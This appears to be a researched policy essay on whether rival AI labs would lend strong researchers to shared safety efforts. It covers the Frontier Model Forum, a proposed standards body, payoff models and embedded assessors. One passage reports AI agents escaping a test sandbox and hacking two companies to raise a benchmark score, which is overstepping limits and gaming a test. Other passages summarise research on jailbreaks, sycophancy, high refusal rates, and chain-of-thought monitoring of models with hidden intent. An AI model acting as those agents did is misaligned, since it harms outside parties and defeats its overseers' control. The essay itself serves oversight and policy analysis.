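The labs' nearest equivalent to a consortium is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined by 2024, according to *Chris Meserole*, BBB National Programs' profile of the Forum's executive director. Members pay fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees the director, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

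The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that show a "willingness to contribute", according to its *Membership*. It draws on its members' technical expertise and has groups working on biological, nuclear and cyber risks. But the number of people the members supply, the time those people spend and the size of each member's fee don't appear to be public.

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has raised just over $10 million from the Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic donors. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists the donors as the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. Even if the companies had paid the first $10 million themselves, they would have averaged only $2.5 million each. MCC, the computer consortium, spent about $55 million a year, not adjusted for inflation.

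The AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers, so the labs don't have to lend their own staff. It has made two rounds of grants, the second chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

One result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes as a test of whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. That is a useful finding from a small grant, but it is weak evidence of the labs' own effort because outsiders did most of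 the work.

In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had also agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. They do this privately, so outsiders can't tell whether some members report every problem they find while others report almost none.

Some of the Frontier Model Forum's work is public. In late 2026 the Forum was inviting comments, due by 21 December, on a framework for dealing with jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

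### Access to each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab relaxed some of its models' safeguards that would otherwise have interfered with the tests.

Each lab found weaknesses in the other's models and some in its own. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes.

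Bowman, Srivastava, Kutasov and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. They also found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models overall, and that every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

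The labs shared less than this might suggest. They tested only models that the public could already use, through the kind of paid access that software developers have. Neither lab had to hand over its training data or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out, but the exercise didn't include it.

Anthropic's report has eight named authors, but neither lab published the hours its staff spent. Each lab's researchers worked in their own offices on a separate task. That made it fairly easy to see who had done what, and a careless test would have embarrassed the lab that ran it.

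Access to a model can also help a competitor. In late July 2025, about a month before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. It accused OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build rival products (WIRED, *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*, 2025). Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety evaluations.

### Researchers' time

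Researchers from rival labs sometimes write papers together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) probably has the most senior group of authors among these papers. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while it works through a problem, and people can read it to look for signs of bad intentions. The paper argues that this is a useful but fragile safeguard, because changes in how labs train their models could make the text less revealing. It recommends that labs track how well the safeguard continues to work.

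The paper's 41 authors include Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who led research at OpenAI; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and several researchers from Anthropic. But it is a position paper without new experiments, and an executive listed as an author could have spent a month on it or only read the draft.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence of joint research. Its 14 authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero.

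Two of the lead authors, Milad Nasr at OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic, had been colleagues at Google DeepMind, so the collaboration may have resulted more from their acquaintance than from any agreement between their employers. Most of the defences were published methods, so the authors could attack them without revealing how their own labs protect their products.

Joint papers are older than the current rivalry. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and about 900 of these choices were enough. Legg and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, were also authors.

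The team presented this as safety research, a way to give a machine goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT. A lab deciding what to share has to consider that a safety technique may also improve a rival's product.

### The planned standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokerage firms. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing the proposal.

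Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on AI safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, an exemption from the laws that limit cooperation between competitors.

That is one company's view of the law, and some legislators seem less sure. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data.

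On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with a joint safety body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

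SAFA would set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors and support independent tests of models before release. It would also spell out what the labs must do to keep their existing voluntary promises. The companies hadn't decided who would have to join or whether SAFA would run tests itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department already does. Meta and many developers of open models weren't expected to be in the first round of assessments. These details come from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report.

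The same account lists people under consideration for the top jobs:

| Candidate | Background | Possible role |
|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | Former AI adviser to the Trump White House | Chief executive or chair |
| Arati Prabhakar | Former head of the White House science office | Chief executive or chair |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former US secretary of state | Chief executive or chair |
| David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and investor | Chief executive or chair |
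| Beth Barnes | Head of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | Scientific adviser |
| Paul Christiano | Board member of the OpenAI Foundation | Scientific adviser |

The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, but nobody had formally approached some of these people, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). None of the six is a researcher on loan from one of the three labs. By early December, the companies did not appear to have announced a chief executive or a budget, and no staff figure was public.

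Some people in the industry distrust the plan. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation.

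A separate agreement with the White House commits the three labs, along with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company will staff its own team, so the agreement doesn't require them to pool researchers.

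### Why standards need different contributions

Suppose three labs want a standard for how well a model must resist requests for help with biological weapons. Each could send an experienced person to meetings for two days a month. Together they would supply 72 days a year, about a third of a full-time researcher's working year. The result would be a document anyone can read.

To invent a better safeguard together, the labs would need researchers for months at a time, computing power, and models to experiment on. The researchers would probably learn a good deal about how the other labs train their models.

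A standards body still depends on knowledge that its members can withhold. A lab may know of an attack that the proposed test misses, and keep quiet because its own model would fail a better test. The other members can't tell from the lab's attendance at meetings whether it has withheld anything.

Members also have a selfish reason to send capable people to a standards body. If one lab's model already refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's refuses 95%, the first lab would want the standard to be 99%, because only the rival would have to spend money to meet it. Sending a senior person to a standards body is therefore weaker evidence of generosity than sending the same person to a shared laboratory.

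If SAFA runs its own tests, it will need far more than meetings. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, so that SAFA could attract excellent technical staff and pay for large-scale computing. Its staffing would be more like that of MCC, which hired outsiders, than that of SEMATECH, which borrowed engineers. Labs would also have to provide their models before release, which OpenAI and Anthropic didn't do in their 2025 exercise.

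### The record by type of contribution

| Contribution | What the labs have supplied | What they withheld or haven't disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Forum fees and part of a fund of just over $10 million | Each lab's share |
| Model access | Released models, with some safeguards relaxed | Unreleased models, weights and training data |
| Information | Private warnings within the Forum, published test results | Who reports what, and how promptly |
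| Part-time work | Co-authors, testers and experts for the Forum, some of them very senior | Hours spent |
| Full-time loans of senior researchers | None on public record | Any private arrangements |

These entries leave out work that a lab does alone and then publishes, which its rivals can use for free. They also leave out informal conversations between researchers, who may help each other more than their employers' agreements suggest.

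Free-riding depends on what a lab could have contributed as well as what it did contribute, so none of this measures it. Fonti and colleagues asked members of the machine-tool consortium to rate each of their partners on both. Nobody appears to have published similar ratings for AI labs, and there is no equivalent of the GAO's reports on SEMATECH's secondees.

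## Would rival AI labs send their strongest researchers to a shared safety effort?

Rival AI labs probably wouldn't send their strongest researchers to a broad joint laboratory, because a lab that lends a top researcher gives up all of that person's work and gets only part of the benefit. Labs are more likely to lend strong researchers to narrow projects, or if every lab has to lend someone equally good. Some strong researchers may also resign to join a shared effort, whatever their employers want.

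### One lab's choice

Suppose four labs start a joint safety project. A strong researcher adds 10 to the value of every lab, including their employer, and costs the employer 25 in lost work and leaked know-how. A weaker researcher adds 2 to every lab and costs 5. One lab's gain depends on what the other three do:

| The other three send | Gain from sending a strong researcher | Gain from sending a weaker one | Gain from sending nobody |
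|---|---|---|---|
| Strong researchers | 15 | 27 | 30 |
| Weaker researchers | −9 | 3 | 6 |

Each lab gains 15 if all four send strong researchers and 3 if all four send weaker ones. But whatever the others do, a lab gains 12 more by sending a weaker researcher, because it gives up 20 more by sending a strong one and gets back only 8 more. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does best by holding back and all of them end up worse off. A lab would do better still by sending nobody, so a project without a staffing rule might have no staff.

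Repeating the project every year could help. Suppose all the labs switch to weaker researchers for good once one of them holds back its strongest. A lab that holds back gains 12 in the first year and loses 12 in every later year, so it will keep sending strong researchers if it values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. If the others need two years to notice, the threshold rises from 50% to about 71%. A lab that expects AI to transform its industry within two or three years may not value later years that highly.

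### Pay, poaching and leaks

Researchers' pay gives a rough idea of how much their absence would hurt a lab, though it isn't itself a cost of lending them, because the lab pays their salaries wherever they work. Senior researchers at Google DeepMind generally earn between $500,000 and $2 million a year, according to 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, and a few packages elsewhere reportedly reach $300 million over four years.

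The largest reported pay offers are disputed. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. An Anthropic co-founder confirmed the offers, but Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay (宁明亮Seerning, 2026, *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*).

宁明亮Seerning argues that companies base their offers to top researchers on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person instead. If that is right, a joint laboratory would have these researchers work with the rivals their employers are paying to keep them away from.

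Researchers often move between rival labs. 钟 reports that Google DeepMind lost two researchers within three days in June 2026. The Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind most current AI models, went to OpenAI. 宁明亮Seerning cites one count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

In the same count, the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers was 0.8 years, which could reflect rapid hiring rather than frequent departures. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%. If it grew that much in a year, at least 60% of the researchers were new, and the median would have been below one year even if nobody had left.

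Poaching would make lending researchers more expensive. If a year in the joint laboratory raised the chance of losing a researcher to a rival by 20 percentage points, and a replacement cost 50, the expected cost of lending that researcher would rise from 25 to 35. The labs could promise not to hire the researchers that other labs lend, but such agreements between competitors can break American competition law.

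Researchers also take know-how with them when they change labs. Researchers at Chinese labs talk about a model's "recipe", meaning its size, its mix of training data and the tricks that made the training work. In job interviews, some candidates already start telling rivals how their team does things, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. The evidence is industry anecdotes, mostly about China, but American labs plausibly have the same problem.

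If rivals will learn a lab's methods anyway, the lab loses less by lending a researcher who knows them. It may still prefer to lend a weaker one. Suppose the lab loses 25 by lending a strong researcher, and 10 of that comes from leakage. Without leakage, it would still lose 10 more by lending the strong researcher than by lending the weaker one, and would gain only 8 more.

### When safety know-how improves products

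A lab has more to lose by sharing a safety technique that also improves products, like the one OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. Such knowledge may be very valuable, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, for more than $5 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

That price would have covered Goodfire's staff and future products as well as its safety methods, so it's a very rough guide. Nobody seems to have studied how much safety research typically improves products.

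Suppose a lab could turn its researcher's technique into a commercial advantage worth 15, which it would lose if the other labs had the technique too. Sending that researcher would then cost the lab 40 instead of 25. The other labs would value the project more, but competition would pass some of their gains on to customers. This problem is much smaller for a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, since few customers would choose a chatbot for its score on that test.

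Product value could also encourage a lab to send a strong researcher, because a strong researcher learns more from the others. The lab would then be sending that person to improve its own products rather than to advance safety.

### Fear of a shared disaster

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. A much worse incident at any lab could hurt all of them through new laws, lost customers or the damage itself.

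To see how much this fear could matter, treat the units in the example as millions of dollars. Suppose a strong researcher would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point more than a weaker one. If a disaster would cost the lab $1.2 billion, that extra reduction is worth $12 million, which exactly cancels the advantage of sending the weaker researcher. If a disaster would cost more, the lab would do better to send the strong researcher. If the difference between the researchers were only a hundredth of a percentage point, a disaster would have to cost the lab $120 billion to cancel the same advantage.

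AI labs are large enough for either figure to be possible. But the argument is incomplete, because a frightened lab may well prevent more harm by keeping its best safety researcher in-house to work on its own most dangerous model. Fear is a reason to send someone to a joint project only if they would achieve more there, for example because the problem involves several labs' models.

The labs also share the benefit of avoiding a disaster, so each would like another lab to do the work.

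### What governments can change

In the example, a government could make all four labs send strong researchers by fining any lab more than 12 for sending a weaker one. If the threat worked, nobody would pay the fine. But officials would struggle to prove that a lab's "rising star" was really its weaker researcher.

So far, American pressure has mainly led labs to pledge voluntarily to hire outside auditors, which they can do without lending any staff to a rival.

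Governments can also obstruct a shared effort. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked the labs to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It has no legal power to demand models, and a shared laboratory that also relied on voluntary access could lose it just as suddenly.

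Competition law is another worry. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton writes that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk antitrust liability. Joint research on safeguards is easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, though a laboratory that found a serious danger might well recommend slowing down.

### When AI does much of the research

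METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, recently spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. It called both judgements highly uncertain, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

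It's hard to say whether AI agents make labs more or less willing to lend researchers. If agents can cover for an absent researcher, the lab loses less work. But a researcher who is good at directing hundreds of agents may be more valuable to the lab than before, and the joint project would want the same person.

The growing use of AI in research also gives labs a new way to hold back. Suppose a strong researcher raises every lab's payoff by 10 when working with the best available model and plenty of computing power, but by only 3 with an older model and a small budget. A lab could look generous by sending its most famous scientist, but provide only the older model and small budget, so that each lab gains 3 instead of 10.

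Computing power is easier to measure than talent, because a meter can record how much the project uses. Model access is harder to verify, because a lab may have a better, unreleased model that the other labs don't know about. A project that relies on AI for most of its work should therefore specify the computing power and model access each lab owes, as well as the people. It would need somebody inside each lab to check that the model the lab provides is as good as the one its own researchers use.

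### What the researchers want

The example treats researchers as equipment that a lab can lend or keep. In practice, researchers can refuse to go, ask to go or leave the lab.

Many of these researchers want the labs to cooperate more. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including senior executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the aim (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). But signing a statement, especially one your employer agrees with, is much easier than spending two years at a joint laboratory.

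Resigning is better evidence of what people will give up. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to build superintelligent AI, and key staff who stayed publicly endorsed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Benton left to join METR and describes former colleagues who are terrified by what they are building but feel trapped, because they expect less careful people to replace them if they stop.

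Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has asked people who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, but accepts that staff have real reasons to stay, including far better access to information and resources (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*).

Other researchers care more about money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly warned staff that more and more recruits come for the pay instead of the mission (新智元, *Anthropic CEO急了*, 2026).

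Lower pay doesn't rule out good recruits, though. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the UK's AI Security Institute has attracted top technical talent despite paying less than private companies. They are praising the institute and don't compare its staff with the labs', so their example shows that a public body can hire very good people, but not whether it gets the best.

Researchers' wishes can change what a lab does. In the example, the lab gains 12 by keeping its strong researcher at home. If the researcher would then have a 40% chance of resigning, and the lab would lose 30 if they did, the expected loss is also 12, which cancels the gain. A lab might therefore lend researchers mainly so that they don't resign. This incentive applies only to researchers who badly want to go, and they may not be the ones the other labs would have chosen.

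### Proposals for a joint laboratory

Several people have proposed projects much larger than one between four companies. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues discuss an "AI Safety Project" modelled on big scientific collaborations such as CERN, the European physics laboratory. The project would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. They also point out that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies building those models, where they may be most useful, and that companies might refuse access for security reasons.

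Physicists have to share particle accelerators because no single university could afford one. The leading AI labs already have their own computers and models, so their researchers would be giving up better equipment to join a shared laboratory unless it were extremely well funded.

Bengio has compared the effort needed to build safe AI for the whole world to the Manhattan Project, according to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*. He has started on a smaller scale with LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, Bengio writes, and there is a plan to raise billions more. $200 million would pay 50 researchers $2 million a year each for two years, with nothing left for computers.

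Critics of LawZero's approach argue that it may arrive too late to matter because the most advanced models are so expensive to match and improve so quickly, as Rob Wiblin's interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* explains. A joint laboratory could avoid this problem if the labs supplied it with their own models, but it would then depend on those labs.

The best case for expecting labs to send strong people starts with 2026, when a real incident frightened the head of a leading lab and over a thousand employees asked for help with coordination. The labs also know each other's researchers unusually well because they spend so much time trying to hire them, which makes it harder for a lab to pass off a mediocre researcher as a good one.

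The case against is that a frightened lab has easier ways to respond. It can hire auditors, pay into a fund or publish its own safety research, and the public record still shows no full-time loan of a senior researcher. Labs also guard their methods closely. Anthropic removed from METR's public report most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing the cuts as aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers" (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). A company with that concern about a report will worry more about sending a researcher to work alongside its rivals.

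Rival labs seem more likely to withhold their strongest researchers from a broad shared laboratory than to send them. Most of the events of 2026 show that people at the labs want somebody to coordinate, but provide much less evidence about whether any lab would be the first to give up its best people.

### Staffing a shared effort

The labs could agree that no strong researcher goes unless all four labs send one. Each lab would then choose between a payoff of 15 if they all send one and 3 if none do, and could no longer get 27 by holding back while the others send theirs. The agreement should name each researcher, and the other labs should make the choice, as the manager of Japan's chip laboratory did.

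Researchers change jobs so often that the labs might need replacements every few months. A published list of each lab's most valuable safety researchers would also make it easier for rivals to recruit them.

Labs could rotate researchers through the shared effort and protect their careers while they are away. A researcher might agree to six months more readily than to two years, particularly with a written promise about their job, promotion and shares. They would also need clear rules on what they can tell outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety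 Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

Whoever was right, a researcher considering a secondment will have noticed the dispute. A manager's promise offers little protection if the company can later decide that a helpful conversation was a leak.

Labs may want to keep returning researchers off related products for a while, so that they don't carry a rival's methods straight into that work. But doing so for six months after a six-month secondment would double their time away from product work. Short rotations also leave little time for research that takes years.

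A shared laboratory can hire its own staff instead of relying on the labs to send strong researchers. It can recruit people who already want to leave the labs, as LawZero and the UK institute do. The main danger is that the labs will ignore its work, as MCC's members ignored the work of researchers they hadn't sent. An AI safety laboratory would also need access to the labs' models, and a lab that has just lost researchers to it may be reluctant to give it that access.

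A lab risks less on a narrow, well-defined project. Suppose a strong researcher's month on a shared test adds 3 to every lab's payoff and reduces the employer's by 2, while a weaker researcher's month would add 0.5 and reduce the employer's by 0.5. A lab now gains 1 by sending the strong researcher, whatever the others do, and nothing by sending the weaker one. If all four labs send strong researchers, each gains 10. That is less than the 15 from a full exchange, but the labs would have no reason to hold back.

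These numbers are based on the assumption that a month's work reveals little about how a lab trains its models. That is realistic for tests, incident reports and defences against known attacks, but much less so for research on why models misbehave, because that often starts with how they were trained.

### Assessors inside the labs

Another option is to send independent researchers into each lab, so that the labs don't have to open up to each other. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can require some redactions.

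OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and limits differ:

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | In its first report, how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic can remove confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | At first, misbehaviour in one very large training run | Access covers the selected run |
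| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | It needs OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof to publish what employees tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are | It can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

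Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need to be inside a lab because tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access", but critics say OpenAI's scheme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak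 to more people.

Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get more access during the six-week pilot. But Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can see where OpenAI held back. Members of most consortia haven't made this kind of withholding visible.

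Using assessors avoids much of the four-lab dilemma, because no lab has to lend a researcher to a rival and an assessor can see secrets that the other labs can't. The lab being assessed still has to spend staff time answering questions, and it may send the assessor to whoever is least busy. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's first assessment at Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and around fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. The burden on Anthropic was therefore probably small.

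But checking a lab's safeguards is a different job from inventing better ones. Assessors may find the same weakness at every lab and be unable to tell any of them how another nearly fixed it. To share that knowledge, the labs would have to let assessors pass on some findings or have a few of their own researchers work on the problem together.

An assessor with people inside several labs could also help such a project by judging whether each lab had sent a strong researcher and a current model, and telling the others only yes or no. METR is the obvious candidate because it is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI and relies on donations. It would need to handle conflicts of interest carefully, because it recruits from the labs it would be judging.
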